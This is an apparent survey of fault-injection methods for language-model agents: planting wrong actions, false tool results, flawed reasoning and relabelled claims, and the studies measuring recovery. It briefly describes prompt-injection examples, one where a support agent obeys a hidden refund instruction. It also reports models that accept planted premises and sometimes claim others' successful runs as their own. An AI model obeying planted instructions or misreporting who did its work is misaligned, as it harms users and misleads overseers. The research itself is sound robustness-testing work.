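# Techniques for injecting faults into language-model agent runs

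## What a fault injection into an agent run consists of

Fault injection tests a system by causing a fault on purpose and observing how the system responds. Engineers have used it on electronic hardware since the 1970s, and later on software and networks. More recently, researchers have applied it to language-model agents, which are programs in which a large language model works on a task by taking actions, such as searching a database or editing a file. An agent that works through dozens of steps will eventually encounter a broken tool, a wrong record or a mistake of its own. Recovering from these problems is a different ability from doing the task well when nothing goes wrong, and experimenters can measure it only in runs with a problem to recover from.

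### The agent loop

*ChaosLLM* (Iannillo, 2025) describes an agent as a loop around a language model. Software called the harness sends the model the task and a list of tools. The model replies with an action, usually a tool call with arguments. The harness runs the tool, adds the result to the text so far, and sends it all back to the model. The loop stops when the model gives a final answer instead of another tool call. In the usual design, the model keeps no memory between calls, so its only record of its earlier steps is the text the harness sends, and an experimenter can change that record by editing the text.

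Suppose a customer asks an airline's customer-service agent to move a reservation from 12 May to 14 May. The agent has tools to look up a reservation, search for flights, change a reservation and send a confirmation. In a run where nothing goes wrong, it looks up the reservation, finds a seat on 14 May, makes the change and sends the customer a confirmation.

Such a run leaves two records. The transcript is everything the model sees: the request, its own past actions and the results of its tool calls. The environment state is what the actions have changed outside the transcript, here a row in the airline's reservation database. *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026), a guide to testing agents from the AI company Anthropic, makes the same distinction with a similar example. An agent may write that it has booked the flight, but it has succeeded only if the database holds a reservation. The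 two records normally agree, and many injections work by making them disagree.

### Writing a run in symbols

Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, writes a run as

τ = [s₀, (a₁, o₁), (a₂, o₂), …, (aₙ, oₙ), y].

Here sₖ is the model's full input when it chooses action k: the system prompt (the standing instructions), the tool descriptions and all messages so far. The model draws the action aₖ from a probability distribution π(· | sₖ), which Shah calls the policy. The environment then returns an observation oₖ, such as a tool result. At the end, a scoring function gives the whole run an outcome y between 0 and 1.

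An intervention changes one of these variables, after which the agent chooses everything downstream afresh. Shah implements five:

- **Redraw an action.** The same model chooses aₖ again from the same sₖ. Nothing is wrong in the run, so any shift in the outcome comes from chance at that step and after it.
- **Force an action.** The experimenter sets aₖ, for example to a call that moves the booking to 15 May.
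- **Replace an observation.** The agent's own action stays, but the experimenter supplies a different oₖ.
- **Edit the history.** The experimenter rewrites part of the earlier messages at step k.
- **Swap the model.** A different model takes over from step k.

Shah built these operations to find out which step caused a bad outcome. In the paper's example, a support agent reads a message with a hidden instruction to issue a refund, decides to obey, and issues the refund one step later. The refund call is the visible error, but the earlier decision caused it. Language models that only read the transcript are poor at finding such a step, with a best accuracy of about 14% on the Who&When benchmark. A recovery experiment uses the same operations to trace the effects of a cause the experimenter already knows.

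Because the policy is random, a single continuation after an intervention is only one sample, so Shah runs many and compares the share of bad outcomes. Even then, an early step that did not matter can appear to matter, because redrawing step 2, for example, also redraws steps 3, 4 and 5. Shah therefore looks for the latest step at which a redraw still clearly changes the outcome, and treats that step as the point where the run became committed. All of this requires the harness to rebuild sₖ exactly, which is a separate problem.

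The notation lacks a symbol for the environment state. Shah's demonstrations don't need one because they use mocked tools and leave out real tools with side effects, but a recovery test often does. Let eₖ stand for the environment state after step k. Then oₖ depends on both the action and eₖ₋₁, and an experimenter can alter eₖ without changing the transcript. The symbol also helps distinguish two ways of forcing an action: the harness can execute the forced call, which also changes the database, or the experimenter can only write the call into the history, in which case the transcript describes a change that never happened.

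The reservation run shows six ways of causing trouble:

| Disturbance | In the reservation run | What the experimenter changes |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong past action | The history shows the agent moving the booking to 15 May | aₖ, or the history |
| Failed call | The change tool returns a server error | oₖ |
| False success message | The tool reports success, but the booking stays on 12 May | oₖ, with no matching change in eₖ |
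| Altered database row | After a correct change, the row goes back to 12 May | eₖ alone |
| Changed page | On the airline's website the date field resets before the agent presses "Confirm" | eₖ, and through it the next observation |
| Changed request | After the change, the customer asks for 16 May instead | The history, by a new message |

To carry out any of these, an experimenter has to specify where and when the change happens, as well as the wrong content. In *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026), a benchmark for diagnosing faults from execution logs, each injection has a target boundary, an activation condition (which input, or which call in the sequence) and an operator that makes the change. For the failed call above, the boundary is the change tool, the condition is its first call and the operator replaces the result with an error. The injector also writes each activation to a separate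 record, so the researchers know which fault actually fired and where.

*ReliabilityBench* (2026), by Aayush Gupta, defines a fault by the probability that it occurs, the altered tool response, and whether a retry can succeed. If the second call to the change tool succeeds, the agent can recover by simply retrying, but if every later call also fails, it has to find another route or tell the customer that it cannot make the change. The drawback of using a probability is that one run may have two faults and another none, whereas triggering the fault at a fixed call number gives every run that reaches that call the same disturbance.

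### Fault, error and failure

Dependability engineering, the study of when people can justifiably trust a system's service, distinguishes faults, errors and failures. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as an event in which the delivered service deviates from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the judged or supposed cause of an error.

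Suppose the lookup tool returns the wrong passenger's booking. This wrong result is the fault, and the error is the false reservation number now in the transcript, which the agent uses in its plan. A failure occurs if the agent then moves a stranger's flight. Recovery is anything that happens after the error to prevent the failure. By these definitions, writing a wrong action into the history inserts an error directly, though "fault injection" commonly covers both faults and errors.

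Whether an event is called a fault or a failure also depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) applies these terms to the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. A tool server's crash is a failure of the server, but an external fault for the agent that depends on it. The paper divides failures at this boundary into timing failures, where a result arrives late or never, and content failures, where a result arrives but is wrong or unusable.

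A fault that has not yet caused an error is dormant, and dormant faults can make an agent look more robust than it is. Iannillo gave three OpenAI models, all now old, five small tasks with tools that in some runs never replied. Of the 45 runs with this fault, 15 still ended in a correct answer. In all 15, the agent worked out the answer without calling the blocked tool. Counting these runs as recoveries would be a mistake, because the fault never caused an error.

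Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, guard against this by checking that each fault reached its target before they analyse the run. They dropped, delayed or damaged some of the messages passed between agents in a team. Of 15,882 faults that took effect, 89.4% had a recorded consequence later in the team's work, and 80.2% ended in a failed task. In 1,457 runs the team succeeded despite a recorded consequence, so an error occurred but did not become a failure. Teams in a flat arrangement succeeded in 53.0% of faulted runs, against about 3% for sequential and hierarchical teams, mainly because the flat arrangement often left agents another way to get the missing evidence. A recovery rate like this therefore reflects the agents' opportunities to recover at least as much as their skill.

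### From chip pins to chaos engineering

Early fault injectors were physical. *Fault Injection Techniques and Tools* (Hsueh, Tsai and Iyer, 1997) describes probes that force current into a chip's pins, and sockets between the chip and circuit board that falsify its signals. Other laboratories exposed chips to heavy-ion radiation, which flips bits inside them. Probes gave experimenters good control over when and where a fault occurred. Radiation was closer to a natural cause, but they could not control exactly when or where it struck. Software injectors later produced similar faults without special equipment, by overwriting memory or registers when a timer ran out or the program reached a chosen instruction.

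Large internet services began injecting faults into live systems. Netflix ran a program called Chaos Monkey that shut down randomly chosen virtual machines serving its customers. It ran during working hours, when engineers could respond. *Chaos Engineering* (Basiri, Behnam and colleagues, 2017) turned the practice into an experimental procedure. Engineers choose a measure of normal operation, which at Netflix is the number of video streams users start each second. They assign some users to a control group and others to an experimental group, cause a fault only for the experimental group, and look for a difference in the measure between the two groups.

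Iannillo's tool applies the idea to agents by placing a thin layer between the model and its tools. This layer can refuse a call, delay it, leave it hanging or falsify the result, without any change to the agent's own code. Counting completed runs is less informative for an agent than counting started streams is for Netflix, because an agent can continue fluently to the end of a run with a false number. Someone also has to check whether the answer is right.

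### Why not wait for natural errors?

Injecting faults is more complicated than collecting the many mistakes agents make unprompted, but naturally occurring errors are difficult to study. Hsueh and colleagues gave the standard reasons for computers in general: errors are infrequent in normal operation, field conditions vary so widely that the statistics become doubtful, and a failure in a large system is very hard to recreate. Zhou and colleagues add that some faults depend on precise timing or would be unsafe to wait for on a live system.

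Failed agent runs also come disproportionately from hard tasks. Anthropic notes that each task has its own success rate, perhaps 90% on one and 50% on another. If each of those tasks is run 100 times, about 10 runs of the easy task and 50 of the hard one will fail, so anyone who studies the failures is mostly studying the hard task. The problem is worse when comparing models. A strong model may make mistakes only on the hardest tasks, where recovery is also hardest, and so look worse at recovering than a weak model that makes mistakes on every task.

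The same natural mistake can also leave the environment in different states. Anthropic points out that an agent's mistakes can propagate and compound as it changes its environment. One reservation agent may pick the wrong date before it has touched the database, while another does so after cancelling the old ticket and so has more to undo. An injection lets the researcher place one error at one step in one known state, and vary only the model or only the error.

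The drawback of injection is a loss of realism. According to Hsueh and colleagues, it is suitable only for studying emulated faults and cannot supply figures such as the mean time between failures. An experiment may show how often an agent copes with a server error, but not how often such errors will occur in use.

### Where the boundary lies

Some related experiments change an agent's inputs before the run begins. In *AgentPerturb*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) altered one of four inputs: the user's request, the written procedures, the context carried over from earlier interaction, or the tool descriptions. They removed needed information, added irrelevant information or made something false, which gives 12 combinations of input and change. They also checked that each task could still be completed. Ten models worked on clean and altered versions of 25 tasks from each of two benchmarks.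 The average score fell from 70.3 to 55.0 on APEX-Agents, a set of tasks from banking, consulting and law, and from 25.0 to 18.4 on Toolathlon, which uses ordinary software applications. Of 30 runs in which one model failed an altered task but had solved the clean version, 27 had transcripts with no remark that anything might be wrong.

This design pairs clean runs with altered ones, as a fault injection does. But the agent starts from a false s₀, so there is no moment at which a sound run goes wrong, and the agent has no good work of its own to return to. A lower score may therefore reflect a misunderstood task as easily as a failure to recover. Carried-over context is the borderline case, since altering an inherited conversation is close to editing the history. Each model also made only one attempt per version, so the averages are more reliable than any single pair.

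Damage to the model itself lies on the other side of the boundary. In *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?*, Rubey, Coalson and colleagues (2026) flipped two bits in a randomly chosen model weight (one of the stored numbers that determine the model's behaviour) and left the change in place for the whole run. In Shah's notation, this corrupts π. The tools and the environment stayed free of faults. The study covers 6,814 runs, including runs without faults. On the one benchmark with several turns, agents still completed the task in 3.3% to 25.9% of the runs that contained a malformed tool call, depending on the model. They never recovered when the model began repeating a single token (a word or fragment of one) up to its output limit. The experimenter does not choose which wrong action will follow, and the damaged model has to notice its own mistake, so a low recovery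 rate cannot be attributed to poor recovery skills alone.

Prompt injection uses some of the same channels as fault injection, but it plants an attacker's instructions in material that the agent reads. For example, an attacker might add a note to a reservation record telling the agent to send a refund to a stranger's card. *AgentCheck* (2026), a testing tool for agents, separates such attacks from failed calls and defective data and grades them differently. An agent passes if it reports a timeout or an outdated value, or if it does not act on a planted instruction. The tool's list of attacks also includes a fabricated fact, which might read exactly like an innocent data error, except that an attacker chooses the falsehood and its position to do harm. The faults in recovery experiments mostly imitate accidents, such as a crashed server, a stale record or a misread date, so an agent that copes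 with them may still be fooled by someone trying to mislead it.

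## Writing wrong actions into the agent's history

The most direct way to test whether an agent can recover from a mistake is to give it one that looks like its own. Suppose the experimenter in the reservation run pauses the agent just before it moves the booking from 12 May to 14 May, and changes the new date to 15 May. This could be done in three ways, each of which tests something different.

### Three ways to book the wrong date

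In a fabricated history, the experimenter writes the call for 15 May and a success message into the transcript without running any tool. In a forced action, the harness runs the call for 15 May and records it as the agent's own. In an altered action, the agent calls the change tool for 14 May, and the harness alters the date before passing the call on.

| Procedure | Transcript | Environment | What it isolates |
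|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated history | A call for 15 May and an invented success message | No database, or one that still holds 12 May | The effect of past errors in the text |
| Forced action | A call for 15 May and its real result | Booking on 15 May | Noticing and undoing a wrong step that had real consequences |
| Altered action | A call for 14 May and a result | Booking on 15 May | Checking whether a correct action had the intended effect |

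If a fabricated history has no database behind it, the agent has nothing to repair, and the experimenter can only observe whether its later output gets worse. If the run uses a live database, that database still holds 12 May, which contradicts the invented success message. The agent then has to handle a conflict between the history and the database as well as the wrong step.

After a forced action, the two records agree, but both are wrong. The customer's message, which asks for 14 May, is the evidence of the error. To recover, the agent has to change the booking again, which is possible only if the seat on 14 May is still free and the fare allows another change. The experimenter can then check that the database and the confirmation both show 14 May.

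How hard an altered action is to notice depends on the tool's reply. If the reply is "Reservation moved to 15 May", the agent only has to read it. If it is "Change successful", the agent has to check the booking again. In either case the agent's own decision was right, so it doesn't have to reconsider it. The AnTrap benchmark alters agents' clicks in a similar way. If the harness also rewrites the recorded call to 15 May, the procedure becomes a forced action.

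### Fabricated histories and self-conditioning

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, used fabricated histories to find out why language models fail at long tasks made of easy steps. They gave each model a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. In the basic version, every turn supplies one word kₜ. The model looks up its number D[kₜ] and adds it to a running sum:

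Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + D[kₜ], starting from S₀ = 0.

The task needs no planning or outside knowledge. If a model completed each step correctly with a constant probability p and never corrected itself, its chance of completing t steps without a mistake would be pᵗ. This falls to one half after ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps, or about 69 steps when p is 0.99. The models did much worse. Qwen3-32B, the largest of seven open models in the main test, was nearly perfect on the first step, but within 15 turns more than half of its runs contained an error. Accuracy on individual turns also declined as the runs went on, so p was not constant.

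The decline in accuracy could have come from the growing length of the text or from the model's own mistakes in it. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones in the same format, controlled the share that were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. When every earlier answer is correct, any loss since turn 1 comes from length. Raising the share of wrong answers leaves the number of turns the same, so any further loss comes from the errors.

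Both causes mattered. Accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting level even when the history was correct, and it fell further as the share of wrong answers in the history rose. Sinha and colleagues call this second effect self-conditioning. They attribute it to models learning largely by predicting how a text is likely to continue, since a text full of mistakes is likely to continue with another mistake.

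Larger models handled long histories better, but not histories containing errors. Three models with more than 200 billion parameters (Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B) were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but became less accurate as the share of errors in it rose.

Thinking mode, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, removed the effect in the Qwen3 models. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because reinforcement learning had trained them to solve tasks instead of continuing texts, or because the harness deleted the reasoning from earlier turns, so they reasoned afresh each turn. Their reasoning did not refer back to earlier answers, so they may have ignored the history without detecting its errors. Hiding older turns also helped a model without thinking mode.

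Asking ordinary models to reason step by step did not remove the effect, but this version of the experiment is harder to interpret. If the experimenter changes only the past answers, they contradict the correct reasoning above them, and the model may learn to disregard its own reasoning. Sinha and colleagues therefore also generated flawed reasoning to match the wrong answers, and the Gemma3 models still got worse.

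The scoring limits what the experiment can show about recovery. A turn counts as correct if the model adds the right number to the previous total, even when that total is wrong. This suits measuring fresh mistakes, because one wrong total does not spoil every later turn. But a model that restored the true total would be marked wrong for that turn. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, add that these histories had no environment behind them, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the text from the effects of past actions.

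Some evidence suggests a similar effect in agents. Sinha and colleagues reviewed annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and judged that about 20% on GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks in text) resembled self-conditioning. This evidence is weak, since an agent may also repeat itself because it is stuck on a hard task. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) provides more direct evidence from small language-model agents. The record of a failed tool call made the model more likely to write the same call again, on every model tested and in both environments. The study attributes this to the call's wording remaining in the text, rather than to a failure to read the error message.

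A real history may also contain repairs, which these fabricated ones leave out. *When to Intervene?* (2026), a study of how agents recover on their own, found that agents that had already recovered from one error recovered from 76.0% of later errors of the same type, compared with 47.5% of later errors of a different type. Some types of error may be easier to fix, so the gap does not prove that the earlier repair helped.

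### Wrong values and extra text

Sinha and colleagues replaced old answers without adding turns, but many injections make the transcript longer, and the extra text may do harm by itself. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) tested this on Qwen3-8B without thinking mode. In each run, the model processed 400 records, one per message, and for each record wrote a line with a counter that rises by one, a code, the sum of two numbers and a copied token. With no text added, the counter was right in all 8,000 steps of 20 runs.

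Serval then placed a block of irrelevant prose and made-up codes before each record. The counter went wrong in all 20 runs, and in all 20 on a second machine, while the error rate for codes and sums showed no clear change. A useful block, which listed the codes seen so far, also broke the counter in every run. To separate the effects of content and form, Serval built a third block with the same layout as the useful list and nearly the same length, but with codes that never occurred in the task. Over 200 steps, the counter failed in 19 of 20 runs with each block. The ratio of the two error rates was 0.91, with a 95% interval from 0.34 to 2.5, which is too wide to show that the blocks were equally harmful. Still, text without mistakes can disrupt a run, so an experimenter who adds a wrong step and compares the result with an unedited run may partly be measuring the effect of adding text, not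 just the effect of the mistake.

In another experiment, Serval planted a real error without adding a block. It raised the counter in one of the model's own past lines by 10, around step 100, and changed nothing else. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the wrong number and had not returned to the true count 20 steps later. The transcript contained evidence of the error, but the model would have had to count more than a hundred records to use it. When a reminder of the true count came before each later message, all 20 runs returned to that count within two steps.

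Serval also tested whether the reminder helped only because it added text. With the irrelevant prose before every record, the counter failed in 15 of 20 runs over 200 steps. It failed in none of the runs when the reminder was added after the prose, and in 19 when neutral text of the same length was added there instead.

Serval's scoring counts continuing from a wrong number as an error, while Sinha and colleagues count it as a correct update. Serval's experiment therefore measures whether the model carries a false value forward, and the other measures how much more often the model makes new mistakes. Serval's results come from one small model and a very simple counter, and may not hold for models that reason before they answer.

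### Replaying errors in computer-use runs

Forcing a wrong action requires an environment where the error can persist. Recent studies use computer-use agents, which operate ordinary desktop software through screenshots, mouse and keyboard.

In *Lost in Recovery*, Bang, Park and colleagues (2026) started from successful runs on OSWorld and WindowsAgentArena, two sets of desktop tasks. They replayed each run's actions three times and kept the run only if all three replays succeeded. They then replayed a run up to a chosen step and told an agent built on the same model to drift off course, usually for one step in the short version and up to five in the long one. They kept cases that the benchmark's checker scored as failures, and dropped those in which the screen had hardly changed. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 on OSWorld, 1,921 candidate cases passed the replay check, 1,335 remained after the drift,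 and the final test used 120.

The agent then either continued with its task or received an instruction to restore the earlier state. Bang and colleagues counted a recovery only if the screen matched the earlier one and replaying the original run's remaining actions from there completed the task. The instruction raised the success rate by 17.86 percentage points on average. Without it, EvoCUA-32B, an open model trained for computer use, restored the earlier state in fewer than 1% of cases.

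This criterion is stricter than ordinary recovery. In the reservation run, an agent that moves the booking straight from 15 May to 14 May fixes the problem but does not restore the earlier state, in which the booking was on 12 May. The low rates without an instruction show that agents rarely retrace their steps, but not how often they would have finished the task another way.

Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CUA-Recovery*, used mistakes that agents had made on their own. They combined existing office and web tasks into longer workflows and computed the correct value at every step. Six agents attempted the workflows. In each failed run, the researchers looked for the root cause, which they defined as the earliest action that the agent did not undo and before which the task could still be completed. Experts repaired unrelated earlier mistakes. The researchers then replayed the run to a point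 between 0 and 25 steps after the root cause and checked that the replay reproduced the recorded state. This gave 2,250 starting states from 619 failed runs.

Each agent resumed from states reached in its own failed runs, with the old history and no warning that anything was wrong. A state counted as solved if any of three attempts completed the task, yet the highest share solved at any depth was 25.5%, by GPT 5.5. No agent recognised more than 44.0% of the inherited errors at any depth. Recognising the error made little difference to success. Averaged over the six agents, 15.6% of the runs that recognised it succeeded, against 12.2% of the runs that did not. Agents often identified a problem and then left the affected data unchanged, or repaired only some of the consequences.

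The way the errors were selected probably lowers these figures. A mistake that the agent fixed could not be a root cause, so the test contains only errors that the agent had already failed to repair once. The later starting points are an even narrower selection, because Hu and colleagues skipped any point after the error had become explicit. The number of states falls from 602 immediately after the root cause to 231 at 25 steps, and those 231 contain the better hidden errors. Comparing depths therefore mixes the effect of delay with the effect of using different cases.

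Bu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had earlier built a similar test in *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors*, from shorter runs and with errors made by 12 agents. Qwen3-VL-Plus completed 46.1% of tasks when it took control one step after the mistake, and 33.5% when it took control five steps after. Errors in planning or in judging progress were much harder to recover from than misplaced clicks.

### Do planted errors resemble real ones?

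The main objection to these procedures is that planted errors may differ from the errors models make themselves. The evidence supports this objection for errors that designers write by hand. Hu and colleagues compared their 619 agent failures with a sample from GUI-Reflection, a training set built by inserting errors into successful runs. Execution errors, such as clicking the wrong button, made up an estimated 71.2% of the inserted errors but only 19.1% of the agents' own. The inserted errors were also visible immediately, while the agents' own took a median of 17 steps to become explicit. Planning errors are harder to recover from than execution errors, so a test made mostly of planted wrong clicks probably overstates how well agents recover.

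The forced booking on 15 May has the same weakness, because the next result shows the wrong date, contradicting the customer's request. A more natural error might begin with the agent misreading the request. It would then search for seats on 15 May, choose one and book it, and each step would seem to confirm the last. Bang and colleagues reduced the mismatch by having the same model produce the error, but a model told to make an error does not hold the false belief that usually causes one.

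Using errors from another model can also make agents harder to compare. Bu and colleagues had to convert each recorded step into the format of the agent taking over, and they trust the trend within one agent more than comparisons between agents. Another model's errors can still mislead an agent. In *FutureSim* (2026), where agents forecast real events as the test replays them, stronger models that started from the weakest model's predictions stayed too close to them. Hu and colleagues trained a model on recoveries and had it take over Kimi-K3's failed runs immediately after the root cause. It recognised 25.0% of the errors, compared with 13.9% for Kimi-K3 itself, but the training could explain that difference as easily as the change of model.

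None of these studies directly compares how one model responds to its own wrong action, a planted one and another model's, from the same frozen state and with the same consequences. Such an experiment would also have to control who appears to have made the error, and some providers restrict the prefill it needs. A simpler partial check is to sample the reservation agent's next action several hundred times from the point just before the change. If the agent sometimes books 15 May on its own, those runs provide natural errors to compare with the forced one. If it never does, the agent rarely makes this mistake at that point, and the recovery rate after the forced booking may not apply to the mistakes it does make.

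## Inserting wrong reasoning and changing who appears to have made the error

Wrong actions often start with wrong reasoning. Reasoning models write out their thinking before they act, so an experimenter who controls that text can insert a mistake before the agent has done anything. In the reservation run, the experimenter lets the agent start thinking about the request, adds the sentence "The customer wants to fly on 15 May", and lets the model continue. The booking is still on 12 May, and the customer's message asking for 14 May is still in the transcript. Because the agent has nothing to undo, the run tests only whether the model checks a premise that it seems to have reached itself.

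### From testing faithfulness to testing recovery

The method comes from *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which tested whether a model's written reasoning, its chain of thought, determines its answer. The researchers collected a model's reasoning on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. A second model rewrote one sentence to contain a mistake, and the first model continued from there to a new answer. In one example, the original reasoning calculated 24% of 30% and reached the correct answer, 7.2%. After the second model changed 24% to 20%, the first model calculated 6% and chose 4.67% because 6% was not an option.

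Lanham and colleagues measured how often inserting a mistake into the reasoning changed the answer, averaging over the mistake's position to get a score from 0 to 1. The score was 0.52 for algebra word problems and 0.07 for easy school science questions. The model answered 96% of the science questions correctly with or without reasoning, so a mistake in the reasoning could have little effect.

Using the test to measure recovery therefore raises the problem of dormant faults again, since an unchanged answer may mean only that the model never relied on the reasoning. A recovery test needs tasks that the model cannot do without reasoning, and someone has to read what the model writes after the mistake.

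Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, used the method to test how well reasoning models recover. They began the model's thinking with one of four kinds of text: empty rambling, a solution to an unrelated question, a solution to a slightly altered version of the question, or a wrong solution to the right question. They left the thinking unfinished so that the model could still change course. The main test gave mathematics, science and coding questions to five models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, all trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1.

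Every kind of inserted text lowered accuracy, in the worst case by 92% of its original level. The larger models recognised unrelated thoughts almost perfectly when Yang and colleagues asked them whether a thought was about the right question, but the same thoughts lowered their accuracy when inserted into their own thinking. With short unrelated thoughts, the smallest model was 1.3 times as accurate as the largest. Adding "But wait, let me think again" after a wrong solution raised accuracy, but to at most about half its normal level.

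von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, got a much more favourable result. They began with correct reasoning that each of nine open-weight models had written itself, on 600 mathematics problems that all nine could solve. They cut the reasoning off at one of five points, from 10% to 90% of its length, and made one of seven changes. Some changes were harmful, such as a wrong step or an invented mathematical fact. Others were irrelevant, such as a paragraph from Wikipedia, or harmless, such as a correct step written by another model. Each model then continued eight times from each altered text. Most models reached the right answer in at least five of the eight continuations on nearly every problem, though early changes did more harm than late ones.

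The two studies used several of the same models, so their results probably differ mainly because of their designs. Yang and colleagues gave the model complete wrong solutions, including a final answer, and none of its own correct work. von Recum and colleagues usually changed a single step and left the model's own correct steps before it in place. They argue that the earlier design is closer to an attack through the prompt than to an error in the model's own reasoning. However, an agent that misreads the customer's request at the start also has no correct reasoning to return to, so Yang and colleagues' harsher test may be the better guide to that kind of mistake. *Can Large Reasoning Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?* (2025) describes an intermediate design, in which the model starts from a single reasoning step that contains one subtle error, and the rest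 of the step follows logically from that error.

The style of an agent's reasoning can affect its accuracy, as well as the content. In the study by von Recum and colleagues, about 15% of sentences in undisturbed reasoning expressed doubt, with phrases such as "wait" or "let me check". Most changes to the reasoning raised this share for a few sentences. Paraphrasing the reasoning so far halved it and led to the most consistent drop in accuracy, even though the paraphrase kept the meaning. An experimenter who rewrites an agent's hesitant notes in tidy prose may therefore make the agent less likely to recover from errors, even without inserting any.

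The harmless changes also help interpret increases in reasoning length. A wrong step made the reasoning 9% to 32% longer in eight of the nine models. The ninth model's reasoning (Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus) became almost five times as long, but the same happened after a correct step from another model, so the error did not cause the increase.

These tests all use questions with a single final answer, so a model that notices the error late only has to write some extra text. An agent may already have acted on the error, for example by changing a booking. High recovery rates on mathematics problems could therefore overstate how well the same model would recover in an agent run.

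### The same claim under another name

The harness labels each message with a role, which tells the model whether the text came from the user, a tool, the system or the model itself. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) tested whether this label affects how a model treats a wrong claim. They added a false statement, such as 5 × 16 = 96, to a model's reasoning as a new thought, and kept the problems where the model did not correct it within two more turns. They then told the model to audit its reasoning. In some runs, they first showed it an exact copy of the claim as a user message, a calculator result or an entry in a system memory block.

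The experiment tested nine models in 12 model-subject combinations, with 30 problems in each. A judge model decided whether each reply explicitly identified the claim as wrong. The table gives the share that did for five of the combinations.

| Model and subject | Claim only in own thought | Copy from user | Copy from tool | Copy in memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, arithmetic | 0% | 60% | 3% | 87% |
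| Llama-3.3-70B, logic | 0% | 93% | 27% | 77% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, arithmetic | 17% | 43% | 43% | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, arithmetic | 53% | 93% | 90% | 93% |
| gpt-oss-20B, arithmetic | 77% | 93% | 80% | 93% |

In 10 of the 12 combinations, at least one external role raised the rate significantly, and the best role in each of these added 23 to 93 percentage points. One of the two exceptions was gpt-oss-20B, a reasoning model that already flagged most of the errors without a copy.

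The original claim stayed in the thought, so the copy also repeated it and drew attention to it. Chen and colleagues checked this on Qwen2.5-72B by placing the second copy in the model's own thought too, which raised the rate only from 17% to 23%. The rate was 33% to 40% when the copy was in plain brackets or an unlabelled wrapper, and 70% when it was in the memory block. But it was only 30% when the copy was in a system message with a nonsense word in place of "memory". For this model, the word "memory" therefore seems to have mattered more than the system role.

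The score measures whether a model flags the error, not whether it recovers from it. With the audit instruction alone, Qwen2.5-72B still gave the right final answer on 77% of the problems and Llama-3.3-70B on 70%. They usually worked out the correct value again without mentioning the wrong one. No external role changed these figures significantly, and Llama's accuracy with the memory copy was 57%, the lowest of its five conditions. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models can check their own claims but have not learned to treat them as open to objection. That fits the flagging results, but relabelling an error did not improve the models' final answers.

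Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, call this kind of change a provenance swap because it changes only the apparent source of the content. The effect may be smaller in newer models. DeepSeek-R1 flagged the error in all of a small number of trials, with or without a copy, but Qwen3-30B, another reasoning model, still gained 30 points from the memory copy.

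A model may also fail to question an error that comes from an external source. *XYEval* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) added a plausible but wrong suggestion from the user to tasks from six benchmarks, phrased as an opinion such as "I think the issue is in…". The original task and its correct solution stayed valid. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate fell from 67.4% to 36.0%. Claude Opus 4.8's fell only from 67.9% to 61.7%, but the two models received different suggestions. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote its own for this benchmark, while Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote Claude's.

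Unlike in the role experiment, the models in these runs were not told to look for errors, which may have made the user's claim more persuasive. But adding a system instruction to watch for misleading suggestions, as Wu and colleagues did, reversed only part of the loss.

### Keeping the author fixed

These results affect any comparison between injection techniques. Suppose an agent corrects a wrong date in a tool result more often than a wrong date in its own past call. The agent may handle bad data better than bad actions, or it may object more readily to text from someone else. To compare techniques, the experimenter has to keep the apparent author the same or test each error under each apparent author.

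Some claims change meaning when a different speaker makes them. For example, "The customer wants to fly on 15 May" becomes a new request rather than an error if the customer says it. A claim that is false whoever states it works better, such as a fare difference of 40 dollars when the two listed fares differ by 60, because the agent can check it the same way for any speaker.

A model may also not treat inserted text as its own, even when the text is labelled that way. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether models can tell that someone else wrote part of their earlier output. They asked models for simple preferences, such as indie or blockbuster games, and inserted text in the model's name that argued for the option it normally rejects. When asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.5 disowned the inserted text in 9% to 35% of cases, depending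 on where it appeared, and never disowned text it had written. It often went back to its usual preference without noticing the insertion. Text that didn't match a model's style mainly made the model more likely to disown it, while text that didn't match its preference mainly made it more likely to return to its usual answer.

In agent runs, the signals can be accidental. Wang and colleagues found that their test software had added hidden formatting tags to the assistant messages it reloaded, and that Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned these tags as a clue. Removing the tags changed the results substantially. Some models were also more likely to claim successful coding runs as their own than failed ones, so asking a model whether it wrote something is not a reliable check by itself. It is safer to write planted errors in the model's own style and to give a control run a correct step that is equally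 foreign to the model.

Instead of inserting wrong reasoning, an experimenter can get the model to write it. The AnTrap benchmark does this by giving the agent false observations, but the agent then has to deal with misleading evidence as well as its own mistake.

### What hosted models permit

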